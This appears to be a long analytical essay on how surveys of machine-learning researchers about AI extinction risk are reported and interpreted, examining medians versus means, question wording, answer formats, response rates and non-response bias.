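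A careful reader could have noticed that IFLScience confused the median with the mean, because its article also reports that between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave answers above 10 percent. If 47 percent of a group answer at least 10 percent, they alone contribute at least 4.7 points to the group's mean. The mean could then be 5 percent only if nearly all of them answered exactly 10 percent and nearly everyone else answered zero.

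Probably the most common error is treating the median as a shared opinion, which can happen even when the number is correct. Gizmodo's sentence that leading AI scientists see a 5 percent chance gives the impression that they agreed on that figure. Even a careful summary can omit the word "median". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on research directions, quotes a summary of the 2016 results that gives the "median probability" of the good outcomes. The next sentence, on the bad outcomes, says only that "the probability was 10%" and then gives 5 percent for "extremely bad". Anyone who copies only that second sentence will present the middle of a wide range as a joint forecast.

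Accurate reporting takes little extra space. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes the general extinction question in full, then gives the median, the mean and the number of people who answered that question.

### Choosing a summary

The median is the right figure for describing a typical respondent's view, since extreme answers cannot raise or lower it much. It is more informative when shown with the range of the middle half of answers. On the general extinction question, half of the respondents gave 5 percent or more, and the middle half of answers ran from about 1 to 20 percent. Adamczewski recommends showing this range for the date questions, and he is more confident about this than about any other change he proposes.

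Someone who needs a single probability for a decision has reason to prefer the mean. Suppose a government is deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe that would cost L, and has no reason to trust one respondent more than another. If a respondent's probability is p, the expected loss is p × L. The average of these losses is the mean probability times L, or 0.162 × L for the ten invented answers. Using the median would give 0.05 × L, as if the people who answered 40 and 80 had answered 5. The calculation depends on giving everyone equal weight, and a government that considers the highest answers careless or overconfident should use a lower number.

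The share of respondents at or above a stated probability directly measures how common concern is among AI researchers. Neither average is much use for this. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extinction-level outcome, depending on which question they saw.

Comparisons between groups need both the median and the mean, because the size of the gap can depend heavily on which is used. Before the event at Harvard, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, and its mean was 50.5 percent. If the median is taken as 50 percent, the middle of that range, it was ten times the AI researchers' median, while the audience's mean was only about three times the researchers' mean.

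## Judging how much the wording changed the answer

These researchers' answers about dates are the clearest evidence that wording can sway them. In 2023, their combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task by 2047, and the same chance of being able to do every job by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 1,714 people who answered about tasks should hold much the same views, on average, as the 774 who answered about jobs.

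If wording can move a forecast by seven decades, it might also have produced the widely cited 5 percent estimate of extinction risk. Different random groups answered different versions of the extinction question, so anyone can check whether their answers are consistent.

### What wording did to the dates

The question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is about tasks, and the question on full automation of labor is about jobs. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the combined forecast for each.

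| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two groups' 50 percent dates were 69 to 104 years apart in every survey, so the gap isn't due to one unusual sample. Their 10 percent dates were only 10 to 21 years apart. Both groups thought an early arrival was possible, but the group asked about jobs thought a very late one was much more likely.

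The paper says the cause of the 69-year gap is unknown. It notes that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents who expect a great war or a collapse might therefore give later dates for full automation. But many of them would have to expect such a disruption for it to explain a gap this large.

A more promising explanation is the order of the questions. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, people in that group estimated dates for four particular occupations, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Their most common choices were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Someone who has just imagined replacing a mathematician or a surgeon has a hard case in mind, and full automation cannot come before the hardest case. The HLMI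 group could answer without thinking of any hard task. The authors also suspect, from testing the questions on people, that some respondents think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or estimate when employers will actually replace workers.

A third estimate in the paper is closer to the HLMI date. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At the same rate of progress, the median answer implies human-level performance in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This only weakly supports the HLMI date, because the projection treats each area separately and ignores any acceleration.

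The gap between tasks and jobs may partly reflect a real difference in meaning, but that can't explain the gap between the surveys' two ways of asking for dates. Half of the respondents name years for fixed probabilities, and the other half give probabilities for fixed years. (The longest period is 40 years for HLMI and 50 for other milestones. An earlier survey used 40 by mistake, and the team kept it so that results stay comparable.) In 2023, the first group reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years and the second after 34. The first group's answers imply a chance of a little over one half within 20 years, and the second group put it well below that.

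Grace and colleagues had already found this effect in 2016, in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies. Asking about fixed years has produced later dates in each survey since. Nobody knows which format gives the more accurate forecast, so the team weights them equally. The published date of 2047 depends partly on that choice, because the fixed-years format alone would have given 2057 and the other format 2040.

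Some changes of wording make almost no difference. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and for half of the respondents it added work on bias in AI models to the examples of such research. The two groups, 1,329 people in total, gave practically the same answers. Wording effects have to be measured case by case, and the large effects found for dates don't carry over directly to the probability of extinction, because a slight drop in confidence can move a predicted date a century later, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 100%.

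### Loss of control against extinction from any cause

The loss-of-control question had a higher median than the general extinction question in both 2022 and 2023, although it covers only one route to the same outcome. A median can jump between round numbers when only a few answers change, but the loss-of-control question also had the higher mean, at 20.5 percent against 15.7 percent in 2022 and 19.4 percent against 16.2 percent in 2023.

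Each respondent saw only one of these questions, so no individual has contradicted himself. The contradiction is between two random groups, and one of them might by chance have contained more worried people. To test this, divide the difference between the means by its standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary from one random split to the next:

z = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

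where m is a group's mean, s the standard deviation of its answers and n their number. The preprint reports all of these.

For 2022, the difference is 4.8 points with a standard error of about 2.7, so z is about 1.75. Two groups with identical views would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about 8 times in 100, so AI Impacts was right to mention chance as a possible explanation at the time. The 2023 groups were several times larger. Their difference of 3.2 points has a standard error of about 1.2, so z is about 2.7, and chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 7 times in 1,000. Pooling both years gives a difference of about 3.5 points, and chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly 2 times in 1,000.

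So chance is now a poor explanation for the difference between the wordings, although the evidence isn't overwhelming. The share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent differed by only about 4 points in 2023, and that difference alone could be luck. The effect is also small, since naming loss of control raises the mean answer by about a fifth.

One likely cause is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. People often judge a detailed story more probable than a more general one that includes it, because the details make it easier to picture. In one of their experiments, some people estimated the chance of a flood in North America that drowns more than a thousand people, and others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that causes such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though an earthquake is only one of many possible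 causes of such a flood. Respondents to the general extinction question, like the people asked only about a flood, have to think up the causes themselves.

Another possibility is that some respondents read the question hurriedly, assumed that humans would be unable to control advanced AI, or at least that such AI would exist, and estimated only the chance of what would follow. Their answer would then be a conditional probability, which can be higher than the unconditional one without contradiction. If respondents thought there was an 84 percent chance that advanced systems would ever exist, and saw no other route to catastrophe, a conditional probability of 19.4 percent would match an unconditional 16.2 percent.

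The published results aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right or which of the two numbers is wrong. Mentioning loss of control may have inflated one number, or people who got the general question may have forgotten some of the dangers and answered too low.

Answers to the 100-year question were more consistent. They should be no higher than answers to the general question, which has no deadline, and they were in fact lower. The mean was 14.4 percent instead of 16.2, and 41 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance instead of 47. A drop that large in the share would happen by chance about once in 70 times. At least some respondents seem to have read the words "within the next 100 years" and lowered their answers accordingly.

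### Why "extremely bad" got a lower average than extinction

In 2023, the mean probability was 9 percent for an "extremely bad" outcome in the five-outcome question and 16.2 percent for the general extinction question. The five-outcome figure should be the higher one, because "extremely bad" should include nearly everything that counts under the general question, as well as other disasters. Chance does not explain the 7.2-point gap. The people who answered the general question were a random half of those who answered the five-outcome question, and the gap is more than ten times the standard error of the general question's mean.

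The five-outcome question does tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, but allowing for this makes the puzzle worse. The overall risk is a weighted average of the risk with HLMI and the risk without it, so if the first is 9 percent, the total can be 16.2 only if the second is above 16.2. Suppose the typical respondent gave HLMI an 80 percent chance of ever existing. Then

0.162 = 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × x,

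and x is 45 percent. AI that never matches human workers would have to be five times as dangerous as AI that surpasses them at everything. A few people may believe something like this, because they expect a cruder system to wreck civilisation before anyone can build HLMI. It can hardly be the average view.

A better explanation is that the five-outcome question also offers a milder category, "on balance bad". "Extremely bad" has only one example, human extinction, while the general question also covers permanent and severe disempowerment. A respondent who imagines people surviving without any power might well put that under "on balance bad", which had a mean of 18 percent. If about 7 of those 18 points were for such futures, the answers to the two questions would match. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace concedes that it isn't clear what respondents have in mind. Some wrote in risks other than extinction,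 and in her experience AI researchers commonly worry more about other things. If this explanation is right, a good part of the 16.2 percent is for disempowerment rather than extinction.

The answer format could also matter. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among options tend to start near an equal split and adjust too little. This effect is called partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the question divides the possibilities. With five options, an equal split is 20 percent each, but a question about whether extinction will happen has only two possible outcomes, so an equal split is 50 percent each.

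A simple model shows how this could work. Let b be what a person believes, k the number of options and w the strength of the pull toward the equal split. The stated answer is then

a = w × (1/k) + (1 − w) × b.

Putting in 9 percent for five options and 16.2 percent for two gives a w of 0.24 and a b of about 5.5 percent. A group with an average belief of 5.5 percent would therefore produce both results if everybody moved about a quarter of the way toward an even split. The other averages seem to fit too, since "extremely good", "on balance good", "neutral" and "on balance bad" had means between 18 and 29 percent, not far from the 20 percent that an even split would give. But people who have no idea what will happen would also produce averages like these.

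If partition dependence affected the answers, it pulled both estimates up. The five-option question would pull someone who believes 5 percent toward 20 percent, and the other question would pull them toward 50. So 16.2 percent would not be the undistorted figure, and the five options would not have lowered the estimate to 9 percent.

The 2022 results count against the model, however. That year, "extremely bad" had a mean of 14 percent and the general question a mean of 15.7. The gap was only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. The same calculation then gives a w of 0.06 and an average belief of 13.6 percent. The format was identical in both years, so it is hard to see why its effect should have become four times as strong in fourteen months. Partition dependence alone cannot explain why the average for "extremely bad" fell between the surveys while the average for extinction hardly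 changed.

A set of questions that appears to have been new in 2023 may also have contributed. Just before they came to the five outcomes, a randomly chosen half of the respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, such as misinformation and inequality. Rating these may have directed their attention to harms that are serious but survivable. Comparing the two halves in the public data would show whether it had this effect. A proper test of partition dependence would need a new experiment, in which some respondents divide 100 percent between "extremely bad" and "anything else" and others get the usual five options.

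The table sets the three comparisons for 2023 side by side.

| Compared with the general extinction question (mean 16.2%) | Consistent answers would be | Mean | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control question | No higher | 19.4% | No |
| 100-year question | No higher | 14.4% | Yes |
| "Extremely bad" in the five-outcome question | In most cases no lower | 9% | Probably not |

### Percentages against odds

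All of these comparisons are between questions that respondents answered in percent, so they don't show whether using percentages distorts the answers. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, and someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely might write 5 percent because it looks like a small number.

The evidence for this worry comes from the 2022 forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, published in 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*. Besides forecasters and experts, they surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Answering in percent, the graduates gave a median probability of 5 percent to human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2 percent to extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample first read examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed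 by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million.

One in 15 million is 750,000 times lower than 5 percent. For extinction caused by AI, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts the difference at nearly six orders of magnitude, which takes the estimate from 2 percent to something like one in tens of millions. All the wording effects in the AI Impacts surveys are far smaller.

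The follow-up, though, changed both the answer format and the examples that came before it. The odds format may have let people express a tiny probability they already believed. Or the lightning example may have been an anchor, a number that people have in mind when they answer and don't move far enough away from. Someone who has just read "1 in 300,000" and thinks extinction is much less likely than a lightning strike will give a number in the millions. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the online post that presented the study, discussed repeating it with more ordinary examples, such as the 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If the answers then went back up, the examples would have caused the drop.

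The experiment is an equally good reason to distrust the graduates' 5 percent and their 1 in 15 million. The lower number would make extinction by 2100, from all causes together, fifty times less likely than the lightning example. It's doubtful that many of them arrived at it by weighing up nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. More likely, most had no stable number in mind and came up with one in response to the question's format.

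### Whether the odds result applies to AI researchers

Grace replies to this worry in the FAQ. She doubts that anyone would write 5, let alone 10 or 50, to mean a tiny chance. She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and that even if it is real, nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable.

She also argues that people who think about AI risk for long enough will come across other examples of improbable events. If such examples made people cut their estimates by a factor of a million, those who had thought most about the subject should give far lower numbers than everyone else. On the direct extinction questions, however, the median was 9 percent among respondents who reported having thought a lot or a great deal about how machines smarter than people would affect society, and 5 percent among those who had thought about it little or very little.

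This evidence is decent but has weaknesses. The preprint notes that people may think a lot about AI risk because they are already worried, which would hide any tendency for thinking about it to lower their estimates. One of its supporting tables also looks wrong. It shows 71 percent of the respondents who had thought most giving "extremely bad" outcomes a chance above 10 percent, but the next table gives a median of 5 percent for what seems to be the same group and question. Both can't be true, because if 71 percent answered above 10, the median must also be above 10. The comparison of 9 with 5 percent is safer to quote because it comes from different questions and doesn't depend on either table.

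An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect probably mattered less for the study's main participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and the forecasters were more fluent in probability.

AI researchers share only some of that protection. They work with probabilities every day, and the form accepted decimals. A quarter of the 2022 respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes no chance at all, so many were willing to answer below 5 percent. But only 10.3 percent of the 2023 respondents had given the social impacts of such machines "a great deal" of thought. Grace cites the 5 percent median among those who had barely thought about the subject to show that worried enthusiasts did not drive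 the result. However, these respondents most resemble the 912 graduates, so the number format may have affected their answers more.

The questionnaire itself may have anchored some respondents on 10 percent. Half of them had earlier named the years by which milestones would have "a small chance (10%)", an even chance and a high chance of being feasible. After several such questions, 10 percent might well have seemed the natural way to write "small". The other half had entered their own probabilities. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the two groups at random, so a difference between the groups' extinction answers in the public data would reveal such an anchor.

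The journal paper doesn't rule out an effect on its respondents, though it says expertise and training should reduce it. That seems about right. A millionfold drop looks very unlikely for people who use statistics at work, but a fall in the median from 5 percent to 1 or 0.5 percent would not be surprising, and no existing result rules it out.

The mean would be harder to lower than the median. If everyone who gave less than 10 percent on the general question in 2023 really meant zero, the median would drop to zero, because they were 53 percent of respondents. But they contributed less than 5.3 points to the mean of 16.2, so at least 10.9 points would remain. Removing those too would require arguing that people who wrote 20 or 50 percent also meant almost zero, and Grace's reply is most convincing on this point.

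AI Impacts could settle most of this cheaply by randomly assigning its respondents to four groups: percentages without examples, percentages with examples, odds without examples, and odds with examples. With as many participants as in 2023, each group would have almost 700 people, and a few dozen would be enough to detect a change by a factor of a million.

### What holds up under different wordings

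In both 2022 and 2023, at least half of the respondents to every version of the question gave extinction or something comparably bad a chance of 5 percent or more. This is the most robust result in the series. It held with and without the assumption that HLMI will exist, with and without a deadline, and whether respondents typed in one number or divided 100 percent among five outcomes. The share who gave at least 10 percent varied more, from 38 to 51 percent in 2023.

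The means are much less stable. In the same year, the same pool of researchers gave a mean of 9 percent on one question and 19.4 percent on another. A sentence such as "AI researchers put the risk at 16 percent on average" is therefore true of only one wording. The difference between a median of 5 percent and a median of 10 percent doesn't mean much either, because the question with the narrower cause got the higher number.

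In her FAQ, Grace calls the finding that most AI researchers see a chance of at least 5 percent "robust across question variants", and this is correct for the four variants that AI Impacts has tried. But comparing them can't reveal a distortion that they all share. All four mention extinction, which critics regard as a way of promoting the idea, and all four ask for percentages without giving examples of rare events for comparison. No one has yet asked AI researchers for their answers in odds, so the finding has been tested in only one number format.

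## Establishing who was asked and who answered

All the answers compared so far came from people who had recently published at certain machine-learning venues and agreed to fill in a questionnaire. In 2023, 2,778 people responded, out of roughly 18,500 whom AI Impacts reached by email. Headline writers call them "AI researchers", which is a larger and much vaguer group. Whether that is fair depends on how AI Impacts drew up its list and on who replied.

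### Drawing up the list

To qualify for these surveys, a person only had to be an author on a conference paper. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues defined their population as everyone who had published at the NIPS or ICML conference in 2015. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts took the 2021 authors from the same two conferences but used only half of them, because another team was planning its own survey of the same people. AI Impacts split the authors between the two projects at random, which makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them.

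Since 2023 the list has covered six venues, with the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) added to NeurIPS and ICML. Grace, in her FAQ for AI Impacts, ranks ICLR with NeurIPS and ICML as the top machine-learning conferences and JMLR as the field's top journal. AAAI and IJCAI are slightly less prestigious but cover a wider range of AI topics. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,375 (42 percent) had not published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, so they would not have been invited under the old rule.

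The field's growth changed who was on the list, even though the selection rule stayed the same. The 2016 team contacted 1,634 authors. In 2022, half of the authors at the same two conferences came to about 4,271 people, so the full list would have had around 8,500. Even if everyone contacted in 2016 had still been publishing there, they would have made up less than a fifth of the full list.

Papers don't always list working email addresses. In 2022 AI Impacts took addresses from the conference papers, other public data and records of earlier surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 team collected about 21,800 names and found addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92 percent. Of the emails sent, 1,607 bounced or failed, so roughly 15 percent of the people named never had a chance to answer. They may differ a little from the rest, because a university address often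 stops working when its owner graduates or changes jobs, and the list may have lost some people who had just moved to a company.

### The invitation, the money and the reminders

The 2016 invitation did not state the survey's topic or purpose. The 2023 emails gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts kept the invitations vague because people who know that a survey asks about extinction may decide whether to take it on that basis. However, the 2023 emails named some of the organisers, gave their affiliations (Oxford, Bonn and AI Impacts) and linked to the earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could find out more.

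Respondents in 2016 received a reward for a survey of about 12 minutes. In 2023 the team tested whether paying people was worth the cost. According to AI Impacts, the organisers put the addresses in random order, then offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate. Four days after the trial began, the team offered $50 to everyone in the main mailing and to the unpaid group.

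Respondents could usually choose a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to one of 15 charities, although in some countries the payment company allowed only donations. Grace puts the cost at about $100,000. The median respondent took an estimated 16 minutes, so the pay came to nearly $190 an hour.

The case for paying respondents is that money attracts people whatever they think of AI, whereas an unpaid survey relies more on those who already care about the subject. But payment can also bias the sample. Fifty dollars means more to a doctoral student than to an engineer on an industry salary, so the reward probably brought in more students than engineers.

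Most people received the 2023 invitation on 15 October and reminders on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd, and the survey closed on the 24th. They had nine days to answer, compared with about eight weeks for the whole survey in 2016 and seven in 2022, so someone travelling that week could easily have missed it. Reminders have a large effect. When Grace tested different invitations in 2022, each version got answers from 8 or 9 percent of recipients, and several reminders raised the final rate to about 17 percent. About half of that year's respondents therefore answered only after a reminder.

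### Counting the response rate

The figures for 2016 and 2022 come from the survey teams' own accounts. Those for 2024 come from the Hungarian report in Portfolio.

| Survey | Who was on the list | Invitations | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
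| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 20,066 sent, 18,459 delivered | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues in 2023 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

A response rate depends on which responses and which invitees are counted. The 15 percent rate for 2023 is 2,778 responses divided by the 18,459 emails that did not bounce. Dividing by all 20,066 emails gives 14 percent, and dividing by the 21,800 names gives 13 percent. Excluding bounced emails is reasonable for measuring how willing people were to take part, since people who never received an invitation could not decline it. The 13 percent figure is better for judging how much of the intended group the survey covers.

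The 2023 response rate counts everyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. It counts another 492 people, who opened the survey but answered nothing, as non-respondents. If AI Impacts had counted only the 2,650 people who reached the end, the rate would have been 14 percent. This choice would have mattered more in 2022, when the 536 people who finished were 13 percent of those contacted. The paper on the 2016 survey also gives a count of 406 respondents, which would make that year's rate 25 percent.

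The 2024 response rate is harder to interpret because nearly a quarter of the answers came from people whom the team had invited by mistake and later removed. The published rate of 10 percent counts these people among both the invited and the respondents. Dividing the 1,580 remaining answers by all 19,874 invitations gives 8 percent, which is too low because the total still includes the mistaken invitations. If the people invited by mistake replied at the same rate as everyone else, the rate among genuine authors was still about 10 percent. The 2023 and 2024 rates may also not be quite comparable. If the 19,874 addresses include some that bounced, in the same proportion as in 2023, the 2024 rate would be 11 percent by the 2023 method.

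The number of answers still fell by a quarter from 2023 to 2024, although the team sent almost as many invitations. This may be because many people on the 2024 list had probably received much the same questionnaire fourteen months earlier, or because December is a busy time at universities, but both explanations are guesses.

### Whether these rates are low

To show that the 2023 survey's 15 percent response rate isn't unusual, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites Hamilton (2003), an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26 percent. Longer invitation lists tended to get lower rates, and the expected rate for lists above 20,000 people was around 10 percent. By this standard, the 2023 survey's rate was good and the 2024 survey's was about as expected. The rates for the 2016 and 2022 surveys were below the median even though their lists were much shorter, but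 low rates are also common in surveys of scientists and other specialists.

This is a weak benchmark because Hamilton wrote the analysis as guidance for industry, when online surveys were new and people received far fewer of them. The comparison is also inconsistent, because the 2023 survey is above the line of 20,000 only when bounced emails are counted, but its response rate of 15 percent excludes them. Including them in both figures gives a rate of 14 percent, which doesn't change the conclusion.

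Response rates from other surveys of AI researchers make a better comparison. In 2019, Baobao Zhang, a member of the 2016 team, and her colleagues surveyed 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 524 responded, or 20 percent. The rate at the same two conferences was 21 percent in 2016 and 17 percent in 2022, so it seems to have been declining slowly. A 2022 survey of people who publish on computational linguistics heard from 327 of the 6,323 people in its target group, about 5 percent. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, with similar recruiting methods, had a rate of 4 percent. These figures support AI Impacts' description of its own rates as normal or high for this kind of survey.

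A normal rate can still go with a biased result, however. Let r be the response rate, m_R the average answer of the people who responded, and m_N the average that the others would have given. The average for the whole list is

m = r × m_R + (1 − r) × m_N,

and the error from using the respondents' average in its place is

m_R − m = (1 − r) × (m_R − m_N).

The error that non-response causes in a survey's average equals the share of people who didn't answer (1 − r) multiplied by the difference between respondents' and non-respondents' average estimates. The response rate doesn't measure that difference. If 60 percent of people answer a survey and give an extinction risk 10 points higher on average than the others would have, the survey's average is 4 points too high. A survey with a 15 percent response rate and a difference of only 2 points is off by 1.7 points, so it is more accurate despite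 having a quarter of the response rate.

Under this formula, it matters little whether 15 percent is higher than Hamilton's figures. At a 15 percent response rate, 85 percent of any disagreement between the people who answered and those who did not ends up as error in the result. At 10 percent the share is 90 percent, and at Hamilton's median of 26 percent it is still 74 percent. A response rate would have to be far higher than any of these to be reassuring on its own. Readers therefore need evidence about the size of the disagreement, which has to come from comparing the two groups.

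### Whether people skipped the extinction questions

In the 2023 survey, 97 percent of participants answered the five-outcome question, and 95 percent answered one of the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. The complaint that only a handful of participants answered the questions about extinction is therefore false for that year.

Most of the missing 5 percent stopped partway through. In 2023, 2,650 people reached the last page, and 2,637 gave a usable answer to one of the three direct questions, which come near the end. So almost everyone who reached the extinction question seems to have answered it, although they could leave it blank.

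On average, 96 percent of the people who saw a survey question answered it, excluding questions that asked for personal details or written comments. Respondents most often skipped the question about how many years it would take for machines to be able to do an AI researcher's job, which 90 percent answered. They were apparently more reluctant to estimate when their own job could be automated than to estimate the probability of human extinction, though the question about their jobs also took more work because it asked for three separate dates.

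The fourth survey looks much the same. Its 1,580 analysed participants gave 1,489 answers to the three versions combined, a rate of 94 percent. The complaint applies more strongly to the 2022 survey, in which more than a quarter of participants dropped out before the end and each of the two direct questions received only about 150 answers.

### Whom the answers represent

If the respondents are typical of the list, the 2023 results describe the views of researchers who published at one of the six venues in 2022. This group is broader in some ways than "leading AI scientists" and narrower in others.

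The surveyed group is broader because the list has no minimum for seniority. A doctoral student who ran the experiments for one paper gets the same single invitation as a professor with twenty papers. So does a statistician or neuroscientist who helped with one project and doesn't identify as an AI researcher. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so the sample presumably includes many students and recent graduates. The 2016 respondents were similar, with a median career of six years. They included many highly cited scientists, although the survey did not select people by citations.

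The sample is also international, with respondents from 43 countries in 2016. Among the roughly 1,600 people in 2023 who gave a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and whose region is known, 39 percent had studied as undergraduates in Asia, 31 percent in Europe and 26 percent in North America. In 2016, 82 percent of respondents worked in academia and 21 percent in industry, with a few in both.

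The invitation list misses many people who do AI research. Someone who published nothing in 2022 isn't on it, however well known. Computer vision, computational linguistics and robotics have large conferences of their own, and researchers who publish only there aren't invited either. Grace and colleagues acknowledged in their 2017 paper that the 2016 sample represented machine learning but not AI as a whole. Adding AAAI and IJCAI has since reduced this problem but not removed it.

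The survey team does not seek out people who study the dangers of AI. Some of them are invited because they publish at one of the six venues, but a policy analyst who has spent ten years on AI risk without publishing at any of them would not be. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than people. The median of 5 percent is mostly the opinion of people who build or study AI systems and have thought about extinction in passing. It is useful evidence of how common the worry is in the field, but weaker evidence of what a careful study of the risk would find.

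The most serious gap is probably at the companies that build the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at these companies are underweighted in the 2024 sample because their employers have been publishing less and less at the six venues. The problem has likely grown since 2016, when more of the leading work still appeared at conferences. The survey therefore tends to miss the people who see new systems months before anyone else. Their absence could bias the results in either direction, because they know more than most academics about what the systems can do but have also chosen to build them for a living.

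## Testing whether non-respondents would change the result

Of the 18,459 researchers who received invitations in 2023, about 15,700 never answered a question. Researchers alarmed by AI may have been more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future than colleagues who find the subject overblown. If so, the median of 5 percent came from an unusually worried minority.

A commenter called lilly argued under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an online post presenting the survey's results, that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk, so they may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. In lilly's view, response rates below about 70 percent generally raise concerns about non-response bias, and medical journals such as *JAMA* ask for more than 60 percent.

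### What the answers prove without any assumptions

In the five-outcome question, 57.8 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of at least 5 percent. Let s be this share and r the response rate. If none of the non-respondents would have answered 5 percent or more, the share among everyone invited is r × s. If all of them would have, it is r × s + (1 − r). With r = 0.15 and s = 0.578, the two limits are

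0.15 × 0.578 = 0.087 and 0.087 + 0.85 = 0.937.

The true share could be anywhere from about 9 to 94 percent. The median is even less certain. Non-respondents make up 85 percent of the list, so the median for the whole list would be zero if they had all answered zero and 100 if they had all answered 100.

Even if the survey had met the medical journals' standard with a response rate of 60 percent, the same answers would give limits of 35 and 75 percent, so it would still be possible that fewer than half of the people on the list would answer 5 percent or more. To guarantee that at least half would, r × 0.578 must reach 0.5, which takes a response rate of 87 percent, and few voluntary surveys of busy professionals get near that.

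The limits are this wide because they allow for very implausible cases, such as 15,700 non-respondents who all think alike and disagree with the respondents. Narrowing the limits requires an assumption about how strongly people's views affected their decision to take part.

### How much selection it would take

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered lilly in the same discussion by asking how large the bias might be. A simple model makes this question precise. Suppose that people who would answer 5 percent or more are k times as likely to respond as everyone else. If p is their true share of the list and q is the response rate of the others, the survey receives answers from the two groups in the ratio k × q × p to q × (1 − p). The q cancels, so

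s/(1 − s) = k × p/(1 − p).

The true odds are therefore the observed odds, 0.578/0.422 or about 1.37, divided by k. The table shows how different values of k would change the 2023 result, with the overall response rate held at 15 percent.

| k | Response rate of those who would answer 5% or more | Response rate of the others | True share who would answer 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 13% | 19% | 67% |
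| 1 | 15% | 15% | 58% |
| 1.37 | 17% | 13% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 12% | 48% |
| 2 | 21% | 11% | 41% |
| 3 | 28% | 9% | 31% |
| 5 | 40% | 8% | 22% |

The median drops below 5 percent once k passes about 1.4. That takes only a small difference in response rates, with 17 percent of the more worried researchers replying and 13 percent of the rest. Because of sampling error, the threshold could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.5.

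Eliminating the minority would take a much larger difference in response rates. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, nearly a third of those on the list would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. A minority would also remain at the higher cut-off. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance. If those people were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true shares would be 24 to 34 percent, and if three times as likely, 17 to 26 percent.

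The mean is also fairly robust to non-response. On the general extinction question, 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. If people who would give at least 10 percent were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they make up only 23 percent of the list, but the true mean is still at least about 8 percent. This assumes that, within each group, respondents gave the same answers on average as non-respondents would have.

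Roughly 40 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance. Christiano calculated that if people with this view had been three times as likely as others to respond, the true share would be about 20 percent. He thought this would be a significant change but probably comparable to the survey's other errors. He found threefold or even twofold selection implausible for a survey advertised as being about AI progress. He based this on what statisticians call the piranha problem, which is that a single behaviour can't have many large, independent causes because they would interfere with one another. If an opinion that the invitation doesn't mention could double the response rate, dozens of other opinions and traits presumably could too. He expected a factor of about 1.5 at most, in either direction, so the true share might be as low as 30 percent or as high as 50 percent.

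This is a good argument that a large minority of researchers are worried. But the median could still be below 5 percent, because a k of 1.5 is enough to lower the share of researchers at 5 percent or more to 48 percent.

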